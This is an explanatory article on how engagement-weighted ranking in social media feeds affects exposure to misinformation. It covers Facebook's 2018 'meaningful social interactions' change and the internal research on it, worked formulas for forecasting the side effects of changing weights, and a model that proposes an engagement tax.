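# Side effects of optimising one value in a ranking algorithm: the case of misinformation

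## How a feed is ranked, and what a side effect is

A ranking system is the software that chooses and orders the posts each user of a social media platform sees. Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube and TikTok all use one. The order matters because users see only a fraction of the posts available to them, so posts ranked far down often go unseen. Instagram reported that its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016, a figure cited in computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023).

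Engineers set a ranking system to increase some quantity, called its objective. The usual objective is engagement, meaning recorded user reactions such as likes, comments, shares and time spent. Increasing an objective can also have side effects, which are changes nobody intended, including changes in the amount of misinformation people see. A platform that is about to adjust its feed therefore has to ask how raising one objective would affect misinformation and how it could detect that effect.

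### One feed request

In *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021), Lada, Wang and Yan, then managers at Facebook, describe what happens when an imaginary user, Juan, opens the app. Since his last login, one friend has posted a photo of a cocker spaniel and another, Saanvi, has posted a video of her morning run. A Page he follows has published an article on the best way to see the Milky Way, and his cooking group has shared four new sourdough recipes. These and all the other new posts from his friends, Pages and groups give the system more than a thousand candidates to start with. It also brings back posts he missed last time, and posts he has already seen that his friends have since begun discussing.

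The system first checks every candidate post for problematic content. A lightweight model then cuts the pool to about 500 posts, because the more powerful models need too much computing power to run on all of them. Those models predict how likely Juan is to like each remaining post, comment on it, share it and so on. A formula combines the predictions into a single number for each post, and the system sorts the posts by that number. A last pass breaks up runs of similar material, so that Juan does not get one video after another. The whole process takes about a second.

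Facebook's Feed still followed the same basic steps in March 2026, according to Meta. It used over 100 prediction models and mixed in posts from strangers after the scoring.

X ranks posts in a similar way, and outsiders have been able to read some of its code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced a paying subscriber's reply through the version released in 2025, as scored for a viewer who does not follow that subscriber. The reply competes with about 1,700 other candidates, and the system drops any post older than 48 hours. A model estimates the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, and a weighted sum of these gives a base score. The code multiplies that score by 0.75 because the author is outside the viewer's network and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, leaving 56% of the base score. Four optional filters can remove gore, adult content, spam and violence,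 but none checks whether a claim is true. Finally, the system inserts advertisements and about twenty other modules.

An audit of this kind reveals more about the algorithm's structure than about its settings. The 0.75s are defaults that X can override in production, and the 2025 release contained neither the prediction model nor the weights in use (X did publish weights in August 2026). X has changed the model since the 2025 release and now describes it as a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) adapted from its own Grok language model. The final score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagement.

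### The scoring rule

The formula that turns predictions about a post into the number that ranks it is the scoring rule. Its general form is a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will react to this post in a particular way, and each w is the weight given to that reaction. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the p's are forecasts, which data can show to be wrong, while the w's are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth.

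Lada and colleagues imagine that Juan is more likely to like Saanvi's video than the Milky Way article, but more likely to comment on the article. With invented numbers, and a weight of 1 on likes throughout:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts 1 | Score if a comment counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running video | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Milky Way article | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

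The two posts tie when a comment has a weight of 3. The video ranks first at lower weights, and the article ranks first at higher ones. The order changes because someone at the platform changed the weight, while Juan's tastes and the predictions stayed the same.

Now suppose the article falsely says that the Milky Way will vanish from the sky next Tuesday. Its score stays the same if Juan is as likely to like it and comment on it as before, and goes up if the false version draws more comments. The formula has no term for truth, so truth can affect S only by changing the reactions.

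Production systems also adjust the sum after calculating it, as X does when it multiplies by the two factors of 0.75. Platforms use similar adjustments for demotion, which lowers a post's score without removing the post. Accuracy usually affects a post's rank through demotion.

### Why platforms optimise engagement

A platform's managers may care about advertising revenue, whether users will still be there next year, and perhaps some civic good. These goals don't help the software much in choosing whether to show someone a post about a dog or one about sourdough because, as Narayanan explains, nobody has a good way to connect one such decision to its long-run results. Engagement data is available immediately for every post shown, even if the user scrolls past it.

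Platforms also collect a lot of data on how users react to what they see. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos. He also quotes YouTube researchers who explained in 2016 that they trained their model on what people watched, rather than on thumbs-up clicks and survey answers, because they had orders of magnitude more viewing data.

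Accuracy produces no such stream. A like doesn't reliably indicate whether a post is true, and Li and Gao note that when a system first has to rank a new post, there is no verdict yet on its claim. Well-being is even harder to measure, because it changes over months and no single post accounts for the change.

### The value wanted, the proxy, and what the score leaves out

Arguments about feeds tend not to distinguish between the value a platform wants, the proxy it optimises, and the values its score omits. These differ in practice, and problems with each need different fixes.

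*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines values broadly, as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Lada and colleagues claim that the value Facebook pursues is long-term value to the user. Nothing measures this value when posts are ranked, so the system optimises proxies, which are measurable quantities that take its place, such as predicted likes and comments. Meta concedes that no single prediction perfectly gauges whether a post is valuable to someone.

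A common problem with proxies is that people game them. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and uploaders responded with lurid thumbnails. YouTube then switched to expected watch time, a better proxy for roughly the same value, which is whether viewers are glad they opened the video. Facebook has made a similar attempt to get closer to what users want by asking them in surveys whether a post was worth their time.

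Accuracy is a different case, because a better proxy for user satisfaction does not necessarily improve it. Even a perfect proxy, which ranked every post by how worthwhile the user would find it on calm reflection, would still rank some false posts very highly. Narayanan remarks that people who consume election misinformation may love it, and a reader who believes a false article has every reason to call it informative. Much of the harm from a false post also falls on other people, and the system never records their reactions to it. Accuracy is an omitted value, meaning one that matters but is missing from the quantity being maximised.

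A platform can still act on something that its ranking score leaves out. Meta also predicts whether a post is problematic enough to deserve reduced distribution, and a rating of "false" from one of its fact-checking partners is among the signals it uses. But this prediction corrects a score built for another purpose. If engineers change the score's weights, a correction tuned to the old score may no longer be strong enough.

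Optimising for the absence of misinformation instead of engagement would not be enough to rank a feed. Stray and colleagues point out that a rule against promoting false information gives no guidance on which information to select. Even an empty feed would satisfy the rule. The system therefore needs a positive objective, and any objective simple enough to compute will leave out things that people care about. Some of those things also conflict with one another. Stray and colleagues give the example of free expression and safety, since letting everyone say anything can leave others feeling threatened.

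### What counts as misinformation

Misinformation here means false or misleading claims, whether or not the person posting them knows that they are. Researchers have no agreed test for whether a single claim is misinformation, so they often judge the publisher instead. A low-credibility source is a publisher that repeatedly puts out false claims, and researchers use posts linking to such sources as a proxy for misinformation when they can't check claims one by one. The proxy is crude because these publishers also print true stories and reputable ones make mistakes, and the results depend on how researchers count misinformation.

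Misinformation is usually a small share of what a feed shows. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) cites research suggesting that untrustworthy content is far from prevalent on social media, but adds that even a small amount may have large-scale consequences. That seems right for platforms with billions of users. Because the share is small, a ranking change can double a platform's misinformation while barely changing the make-up of the average feed.

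### A side effect needs a baseline

A side effect is a change in one value caused by optimising another, and a change has to start from somewhere. Write M(R) for exposure to misinformation under ranking R, where exposure is how often users see posts of that kind, counted in views or as a share of all views. If a platform replaces ranking R₀ with ranking R₁ in order to raise some other objective, the side effect is

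M(R₁) − M(R₀)

and its sign can depend on the choice of R₀. With the previous ranking as the baseline, the difference measures what a particular launch did. A chronological feed, newest post first, gives a reading on algorithmic ranking as a whole. To isolate one ingredient, the comparison has to be with a feed that is the same in every other respect.

A group of experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election supports two opposite conclusions about the same default feed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved some consenting users to chronological feeds and left others on the default. The experiment covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2023). On both platforms, users with the chronological feed saw more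 content from untrustworthy sources. Compared with a chronological feed, Facebook's ranking therefore reduces exposure to misinformation.

Another experiment in the same project removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. The summary in NYU CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* reports that untrustworthy sources made up only 2.6% of feeds on average, and that removing reshares cut the amount of such content by 30.6%. The default feed therefore carried about 44% more untrustworthy content than a feed without reshares. The experiment removed a type of post and left the scoring rule alone, but the logic of the comparison is the same. Both findings can be true because they use different baselines, and quoting only one as the effect of "the algorithm" leaves the choice of baseline unstated.

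The verdict also depends on the value in question. On Facebook the chronological feed that raised untrustworthy content lowered the amount of uncivil content.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised a further problem with the default feed in the first comparison. They objected that Guess and colleagues had not accounted for a series of temporary emergency changes that Facebook made to its ranking after the election to limit misinformation about voter fraud. Readers could therefore conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking suppresses misinformation relative to a chronological feed, when the experiment had partly tested the emergency version. The objection does not show that the ordinary ranking increases misinformation, but it does mean that the default changed over time, so a baseline needs dates and settings as well as a name.

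A chronological feed is the natural point of comparison, and one is often available. Facebook offers one in a separate tab, and the European Union's Digital Services Act obliges the largest platforms to provide at least one feed option that does not rely on profiling the user. But newest-first is also an algorithm, and Narayanan argues that it is no more neutral than the others, since it has its own rich-get-richer effects and demographic biases. It can also differ from a ranked feed in ways that have little to do with credibility. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), an audit of Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections, found that low-quality domains appeared in 5.83% of left-leaning accounts' sessions on the algorithmic feed and 28.75% on the chronological one. For politically neutral accounts, the figures were 32.29% and 43.75%. The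 algorithmic feed's lower figures may reflect fewer links overall rather than better selection, since earlier research had found that it showed significantly fewer posts with outside links of any kind.

For someone about to change a live feed, the most useful baseline is usually the ranking that users would otherwise have had in the same weeks, including any emergency settings. Restoring the old ranking later returns exposure to its old level, other things being equal, but it may not reverse changes in what people believe. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a study in which moving people from a chronological to an algorithmic feed shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction, while moving people the other way had no comparable effect.

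## Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook changed the objective of its News Feed to getting people to interact more with their friends and family. Within a year its own researchers were warning that the change rewarded outrage, and they later linked parts of the new scoring rule to misinformation. This is the best-documented case of its kind because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed a large collection of internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and to Congress in 2021.

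### Fewer comments, and a new objective

Likes, comments and reshares fell during 2017, and people were writing fewer posts of their own, as they had been for years. Hagey and Horwitz reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article, that staff feared users might eventually leave altogether. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams who studied the drop "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they suspected that video and other professionally made content contributed.

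In public, Mark Zuckerberg gave a different reason for the change. He cited research showing that passively consuming media on Facebook was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected people to spend less time on the platform. The two motives are compatible, and one employee gave both in an internal training video, adding that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

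Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). It wanted to promote closer relationships and used a count of interactions as a proxy for them.

### Setting the points

According to Metz's CNN article about the documents, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Facebook's staff had little more than a month to decide how much each interaction should count. They asked over 69,000 people in five countries which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction. The staff also looked at experiments in which some posts had received a few more likes or comments than usual, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The points for each interaction therefore partly reflected how much it encouraged people to post, which they had been doing less.

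The scale for the first half of 2018 was:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained about five or more different words. Facebook then multiplied the total by a factor based on how close the two people were, which was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. So a five-word insult from a stranger was worth 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, the same as thirty likes from strangers. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a non-profit research group, told Metz that the document mentioned no survey questions about the content of posts or comments. The survey found that many users placed little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare earned at least five times as many points as a like.

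Facebook tested the scale at three strengths before launch, and by the company's own measures the change mostly worked. It slowed the fall in comments and, in most places, increased the number of daily users. Posts from close connections were also more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances. But in surveys in summer 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. The change also reduced daily use among Android users in India, and by September Facebook was mixing more video back into feeds in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising MSI no longer increased the number of sessions.

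### What the internal research found

Researchers at Facebook wrote in internal memos that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". A team of data scientists concluded that the new ranking made angry voices more prominent by giving so much weight to reshared material. The finding about reshares is a correlation based on comparing them with other posts, so it doesn't show how much misinformation people would have seen if Facebook had kept its 2017 ranking. But it suggests that a ranking which shows more reshares will show more misinformation, as long as the additional reshares resemble the existing ones. Better evidence for this came from the 2020 election experiment, in which removing reshares cut content from untrustworthy sources by nearly a third.

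Another warning sign came in 2019, when data scientists at the company confirmed that posts drawing the angry reaction were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of Washington Post reporting. This is also a correlation. A reader might click "angry" because they believe a false story, because they recognise it as false, or because a true story describes an injustice. The 2018 scale gave the reaction 5 points in each case, the same as "love". One employee had asked whether counting reactions at five times a like would fill the feed with controversial posts.

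In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook official to complain that BuzzFeed's divisive posts were going viral while its other material struggled. He gave the example of a post about things that white people are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race or attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. He also complained about junk science and said his staff felt pressure to make bad content. Peretti's business depended on Facebook traffic, so he wasn't a neutral witness. But that November a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The researcher also looked at 13 other popular publishers and domains and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. The data was observational, so a shocking headline could have produced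 both the comments and the clicks.

Political parties in Europe made similar complaints to visiting Facebook researchers, who wrote them up in April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they felt trapped in negative campaigning. These interviews are good evidence of what campaigners believed the ranking rewarded, but weaker evidence that the ranking caused the shift towards negative posts, since parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their own attacks.

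An outside analysis supported only some of what the Polish parties said. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, examined the parties' public posts for a Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). He found that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared after 2018. But Civic Platform, one of the two main parties, had already become more negative in 2015, when it lost power. Its rival, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski examined only official pages, so he would have missed any attacks the parties ran through other accounts.

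Researchers studying local parties in the United States compared Facebook with Twitter, which had not made the same change. By the autumn of 2018, engagement with Republican pages had risen markedly on Facebook but not on Twitter, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, cautioned that they could not identify the cause without seeing the algorithm. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio have since used survey data to look for effects of Facebook's change.

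If publishers and political parties changed what they posted to suit the ranking, which is called producer adaptation, the ranking change affected the supply of posts as well as their order.

### Downstream MSI

One component of the new ranking, which Facebook called downstream MSI, favoured reshared material by giving a post credit for the interactions it was likely to generate after someone reshared it. Whether you saw a post therefore depended partly on how you might react to it and partly on how people further down the chain might react if you reshared it.

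A simplified model shows why this favours posts that travel far from their source. Suppose that each reshare of a post earns v points from the people who see it and leads on average to m further reshares, where m is less than 1. One initial reshare can then be expected to earn

v + mv + m²v + … = v / (1 − m)

If the chance that you reshare the post is r, its downstream credit is rv / (1 − m). The numbers below are invented, with v set at 10 for both posts:

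| Post | Points expected from you | r | m | Downstream credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 3.11 |
| Health rumour | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 2.50 | 4.00 |

The photo ranks first by a wide margin if only your own reactions count, but downstream credit puts the rumour first. Of the rumour's 2.5 downstream points, 2.0 come from people beyond the first reshare. People soon stop resharing the photo because it means little to anyone who doesn't know your friend, while a rumour about a vaccine can interest people who don't know the person who posted it. Facebook used a predictive model instead of this sum, but downstream credit created a similar incentive, which was at odds with the measure's purpose of bringing friends and family closer together.

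Downstream credit increases misinformation only if false posts spread further than the posts they displace. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (2024) provides evidence that they do, based on about a billion posts that US adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. Misinformation depended on a small number of active users and spread from person to person in long chains, eventually reaching millions. Other posts spread mainly from Pages, which can reach a large audience in one step. These data don't isolate the effect of ranking.

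### Remedies and their costs

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts reshared to people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Staff later tested reducing the role of downstream MSI in ranking civic and health posts. This reduced the spread of false content in early tests, and Facebook made the change in the spring of 2020. These tests are the strongest internal evidence that part of the MSI ranking increased misinformation, because they changed the ranking itself. Hagey and Horwitz do not report the size of the effect.

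Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the changes beyond civic and health posts, and beyond the few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, where Facebook was already making them. After briefing Zuckerberg in April 2020, she told colleagues that he was open to testing the idea but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". A change meant to reduce misinformation therefore had to leave MSI largely intact, even though MSI had created the problem.

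Another proposal that month would have demoted Pages that used what staff called "manufactured virality". According to TIME, these Pages accounted for 64% of the views of misinformation from Pages but 19% of all Page views. A view of one of these Pages was therefore about 7.6 times as likely to involve misinformation as a view of any other Page. After hearing Zuckerberg's feedback, employees dropped the work to focus on projects with a "clearer integrity impact".

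Reducing the weight of the angry reaction was easier. Facebook had already cut it from 5 points to 1.5 and planned to cut it to zero around 1 October 2020. Staff had also considered 0.5 and asked the communications team which number would be easier to defend in public. Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity on Facebook did not change. This is the most encouraging result in the documents, but Nieman Lab gives no figures for the reduction. Facebook also planned to change the weights of other reactions and stop counting deleted and single-character comments at about the same time, so a simple before-and-after comparison could not isolate the effect of the angry reaction's new weight.

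Facebook had less success demoting individual posts. It could halve the score of a post its systems judged to be bad, which usually pushed the post well down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, so they stayed at the top even after their scores were halved.

### The Big Levers experiment

Facebook's Societal Violence team wanted to know which remedies would work best in a crisis. It announced a comparison in Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal note that described three changes to the ranking:

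- The Reshare Speed Limit slows down posts that are moving quickly along a chain of reshares.
- Reshare Depth Demotion reduces the distribution of reshares at depth two or more.
- The last lever removes downstream MSI for all posts, extending the earlier change to civic and health posts.

All three are content-agnostic, meaning they act on how a post spreads and don't require anyone to judge what it claims. The team valued this because fact-checkers and automated classifiers missed a lot of material in what Facebook called At-Risk Countries. It also thought such measures would be easier to defend than decisions about individual posts.

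The team planned to run the test for a month in most of the highest-risk countries, leaving out the United States. It would put 3% of the experiment's population into three test groups and keep 1% as a control. Besides misinformation and inflammatory content, it would measure "essential content", MSI and the number of sessions, to see each lever's drawbacks as well as its benefits. The team also wanted to know which combination of levers worked best, but three test groups were too few to test all seven ways of switching on one or more of the three levers.

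The note announces the experiment but does not give its results. It describes all three levers as having proven effects on misinformation, but a commenter pointed out that the data linking misinformation to reshare depth came only from the United States. A colleague replied that depth demotions had reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. The later US data in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* would favour the depth demotion over the speed limit, because misinformation travelled through longer chains but spread more slowly than other posts. The same may not have been true in the countries in the test.

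### Facebook's reply

A Facebook spokesperson denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. The company argued that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. Another spokesperson, Dani Lever, said Facebook could not be the chief cause because polarisation was not rising everywhere Facebook was popular. She also objected to judging the feed by reactions and comments, because they do not show how many people saw a post.

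These are reasonable answers to the claim that Facebook caused political division. But the internal researchers had mostly made a narrower claim, that the ranking rewarded worse posts, which could be true even if Facebook had no effect on polarisation. Facebook came close to conceding this narrower claim in a memo defending the change. It wrote that everyone has a "rogue uncle" or an old classmate with extreme views, and that the change had made people more likely to see their posts. It also said that hate speech was down to about 0.05% on the platform, but that figure doesn't measure misinformation.

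The 2020 election experiments partly support the company's position. According to CSMaP, changing people's feeds for three months had a large effect on what they saw but no notable effect on their political attitudes. However, three months is short, and a political party would not rewrite its campaign because a few thousand participants' feeds had changed.

### How far to trust the documents

The documents are a selection, and the copies that Congress received, which a group of 17 news organisations then obtained, were redacted. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin list 37 released files but leave out the first and third parts of a series explaining MSI because they contained sensitive information about the company.

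Readers can also easily mistake an employee's opinion for a company finding, because many of the documents are posts on Workplace, Facebook's internal discussion site, where staff floated ideas and argued with one another. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, written after a conversation with a former member of Facebook's integrity staff, says that reporters, including its author, had been naive about the role of these posts.

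Even careful reporters disagree on details. Metz says an RSVP was worth 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz say 30. Metz also places a line comparing outrage to fast food in the November 2018 memo about publishers, while the Washington Post seems to place it in the report on European politics. These discrepancies matter little here, but they show why it helps to have the original documents.

The documents are good evidence of how Facebook set its weights, what its staff warned about and which fixes its executives turned down. They are much weaker evidence of how much misinformation the 2018 change added. Measuring that would require the experiments' sample sizes, definitions and full results, including those of tests that found no effect. Slate's *Academic Researchers Need Access to the Facebook Papers* (2021) asked for access so that researchers could judge which internal findings were conclusive.

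### After the leak

In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw the ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. Facebook later reduced the visibility of news and civic content more broadly. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* notes that this raised a new worry, because exposure to news tends to reduce misperceptions.

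In January 2025, Meta announced the end of its fact-checking partnerships in the United States. It also told its ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation there, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*. Without that penalty, one of Meta's main protections, how far a false post spreads depends more on the weights in the scoring rule.

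## Predicting what a change of weights does to misinformation

Facebook learned about most of the side effects of its 2018 ranking change after launch. A platform can roughly forecast such effects beforehand from the predictions and weights in its scoring rule, if it also has labels on at least a sample of posts showing which are misinformation or come from low-credibility sources.

### A formula for the side effect

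Suppose that several posts compete for exposure and that each gets exposure in proportion to its score S. A post's share of exposure is then

e = S / ΣS

where ΣS is the total score of all the posts. Give each post a label m, which is 1 for misinformation and 0 for anything else. Misinformation's share of exposure is

M = ΣmS / ΣS

Let c be the predicted chance of a comment on a post and w the weight on comments. Raising w by 1 adds c to the post's score, so the numerator of M grows by Σmc and the denominator by Σc. The quotient rule gives

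dM/dw = Σmc / ΣS − M × (Σc / ΣS)

For each post, c/ΣS equals e × c/S. The first term is therefore the average of m × c/S, counting each post in proportion to its exposure. The second term is the average of m times the average of c/S, counted in the same way. An average of products minus the product of the averages is a covariance, so

dM/dw = Cov(c/S, m), weighted by exposure

The ratio c/S measures how much a post's score relies on comments. If misinformation relies on comments more than the rest of the feed does, a higher weight on comments gives it more exposure. If it relies on them less, it loses exposure. The same result can be written as

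dM/dw = (Σc / ΣS) × (misinformation's share of predicted comments − misinformation's share of exposure)

An engineer can therefore predict the direction of the effect by comparing misinformation's share of exposure with its share of a predicted reaction. If misinformation gets 5% of exposure but 8% of predicted comments, a higher weight on comments will increase its exposure. The same comparison works for likes, reshares or any other reaction, but the result can differ between reactions. Misinformation that is unpopular overall can therefore still gain from a higher weight on the one reaction it attracts.

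### Five posts

The invented feed below has five posts, one of which is false. A like has a weight of 1 throughout.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Exposure if a comment counts 1 | Exposure if a comment counts 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 32.4% | 17.1% |
| News | 0.08 | 0.02 | 14.7% | 13.0% |
| Recipe | 0.12 | 0.01 | 19.1% | 9.2% |
| Accurate argument | 0.06 | 0.05 | 16.2% | 27.7% |
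| False rumour | 0.06 | 0.06 | 17.6% | 32.9% |

With equal weights, the rumour scores 0.12 out of a total of 0.68, which is 17.6%. When a comment has a weight of 15, the rumour scores 0.96 out of 2.92, and its share rises to 32.9%. The accurate argument gains almost as much. The higher weight favours posts that people argue about and does little to separate true ones from false ones.

An engineer could have used the first three columns to forecast the direction of the change in the rumour's share of exposure. The rumour attracts 0.06 of the 0.16 predicted comments (37.5%) but gets only 17.6% of exposure. Multiplying the difference between these shares by Σc/ΣS (0.16/0.68) gives a forecast of +4.7 percentage points when the comment weight rises from 1 to 2. The actual change is +3.8 points, to 21.4%.

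The forecast is too high because the formula gives the slope at a weight of 1, and the slope gets flatter as the weight rises. Raising the weight also increases every other post's score, so the total grows from 0.68 to 0.84 and each extra point that the rumour earns buys a smaller share of it. For a rise of any size Δ, the exact change is

Δ × Cov / (1 + Δ × Σc/ΣS)

With Δ = 1, this is 4.67/1.235, or 3.8 points. The correction matters much more for large changes. For a rise from 1 to 15, the slope alone gives +65 points, while the exact version gives the correct +15.2. However high the weight goes, the rumour's share can't exceed 37.5%, its share of predicted comments.

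The sign reverses if people like the rumour instead of commenting on it. Suppose its chance of a like is 0.11 and its chance of a comment is 0.01. At equal weights its score is still 0.12 and its exposure is still 17.6%, but it now accounts for only 9.1% of predicted comments. When the comment weight goes from 1 to 2, the formula predicts that exposure will fall by 1.4 percentage points, and the actual fall is 1.2. At a comment weight of 15, the rumour's exposure is 11.7%. In this version, raising the weight on likes would increase misinformation.

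### What the forecast takes for granted

Real feeds sort posts by score, so a post's exposure isn't strictly proportional to its score. In the original example, the rumour starts in third place. It overtakes the recipe when the comment weight passes 1.2 and the photo when the weight passes 3.5. Between those points it stays in second place. These jumps should largely average out across millions of users with different posts to choose from, but the size of the effect will depend on how quickly attention falls off down the page. The formula is more reliable for the sign of the effect than for the exact number of points.

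The formula accommodates demotion more easily. If a platform halves the scores of posts it suspects are false, it effectively halves both c and S, so their ratio stays the same and only the exposure weights change. The formula can therefore describe a feed that already has some protection against misinformation, provided the protection multiplies the whole score.

A harder problem is that the predictions may change. The calculation holds each c fixed, but authors who notice that comments now count for more may write posts that provoke comments. Users may also react differently to the new feed, and the prediction models will then learn from those reactions. The formula captures only the immediate effect of reordering existing posts.

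### Why the most active users matter

The formula doesn't explain why false posts would attract more than their share of some reaction. One possible reason is that the people who react most are not typical readers. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models how such people could affect what everyone else sees.

People in the model want to know the true value, θ, of something such as the net benefit of a vaccine. People's beliefs and news items' claims about θ are both normally distributed around it, so most are roughly right and a few are far too high or far too low. People arrive one at a time, see the items in ranked order and click on one. They may then "highlight" it, which stands for liking or sharing it.

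Before clicking, people can tell which side an item is on but not how far it goes. Most prefer their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top. They highlight an item only if its claim is within half a standard deviation of their own belief, and only if they are the active type. The chance that someone is active is

1 − exp(−z^(2α) / 2α), with α at least 1

where z is how many standard deviations their belief lies from the dividing line between the two sides. If α is 1, the chance is zero for someone exactly on the line, 39% for someone one standard deviation away and 86% at two. In the main version of the model, this line coincides with the truth, so the people with the most accurate beliefs highlight the least.

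A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a click followed by a highlight adds 1 + η. The platform ranks items by popularity, which means that each person's choices affect what the next person sees. Germano and colleagues show that clicks on items making a claim y are approximately proportional to

(1 + ημ(y)) × f(y)

where f(y) is the supply of such items and μ(y) is how often people who click on them go on to highlight them. The term in brackets is a scoring rule, with a weight of 1 on clicks and η on highlights.

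When η is zero, clicks follow the supply of news, which clusters around the truth. As η grows, clicks increasingly follow highlights, which cluster on either side of the truth. Moderate users then find extreme items near the top of their feeds and click on them too. The paper measures misinformation as the average distance between θ and the claims people click on. In simulations, this distance rises from 2.4 to 3.6 as η goes from 0 to 100, which the paper calls "crowding out the truth".

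Engagement rises as well, because the ranking shows people more of what somebody wants to highlight. When there are many items, the effect of η on engagement has the same sign as the variance of μ across items, which is never negative. The effect on misinformation has the same sign as the covariance between μ and distance from the truth. Extra weight on highlights therefore always increases engagement in this model, but it increases misinformation only if the items people highlight tend to be further from the truth.

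The paper shows that this covariance can be negative. If people with moderate and extreme beliefs are equally likely to be active, most highlights come from the large group whose beliefs are nearly right. In that case, raising η from 0 to 100 reduces misinformation from 2.4 to 1.7 and still increases engagement. Misinformation can also fall when the truth lies far from the line between the two sides, because the people who are right then look extreme and highlight a lot.

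The result therefore depends on the assumption that extreme users are more active. Germano and colleagues support it with a 2015 study of more than 10 million US Facebook users, in which people at the two ideological ends accounted for a disproportionate share of the sharing of political and other hard news, but not of sport, entertainment and travel. So a weight that does harm in political news might be harmless or even useful elsewhere. Germano and colleagues suggest that sharing may have helped spread accurate information early in the COVID-19 pandemic, before the subject became heavily politicised.

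This evidence shows who shares political news, but not whether that news is false. The model links political position to accuracy by placing the truth in the middle, so that an extreme claim is also inaccurate. Real political stories can be centrist and invented, or radical and accurate. The result about misinformation depends more heavily on this link than the result about polarisation does.

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, including Germano and Gómez, tested the feedback loop on people in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026). Participants recruited online saw a ranked list of up to ten news articles, said which one they would click on, and could then highlight it. Their choices changed the ranking for later participants. One version ignored highlights and used a single ranking for everyone. The other rewarded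 highlights strongly and gave left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants separate rankings.

In the second version, articles favoured by people with extreme views became more popular, and less extreme participants read them more often. The experiment supports the idea that active users can shape what others read. But it changed two features of the ranking at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the weight on highlights. It also measured the political leaning of the articles, not their accuracy.

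### An engagement tax

Germano and colleagues propose making platforms pay for the harm through a tax of τ on every highlight. The platform would then choose η to maximise

ENG(η) − τH(η)

where ENG is the total number of clicks and highlights and H is the number of highlights. A regulator could collect such a tax without deciding which posts are false, since it only has to count likes and shares. The paper argues that a higher tax would lead the platform to choose a lower η, and that misinformation and polarisation would fall.

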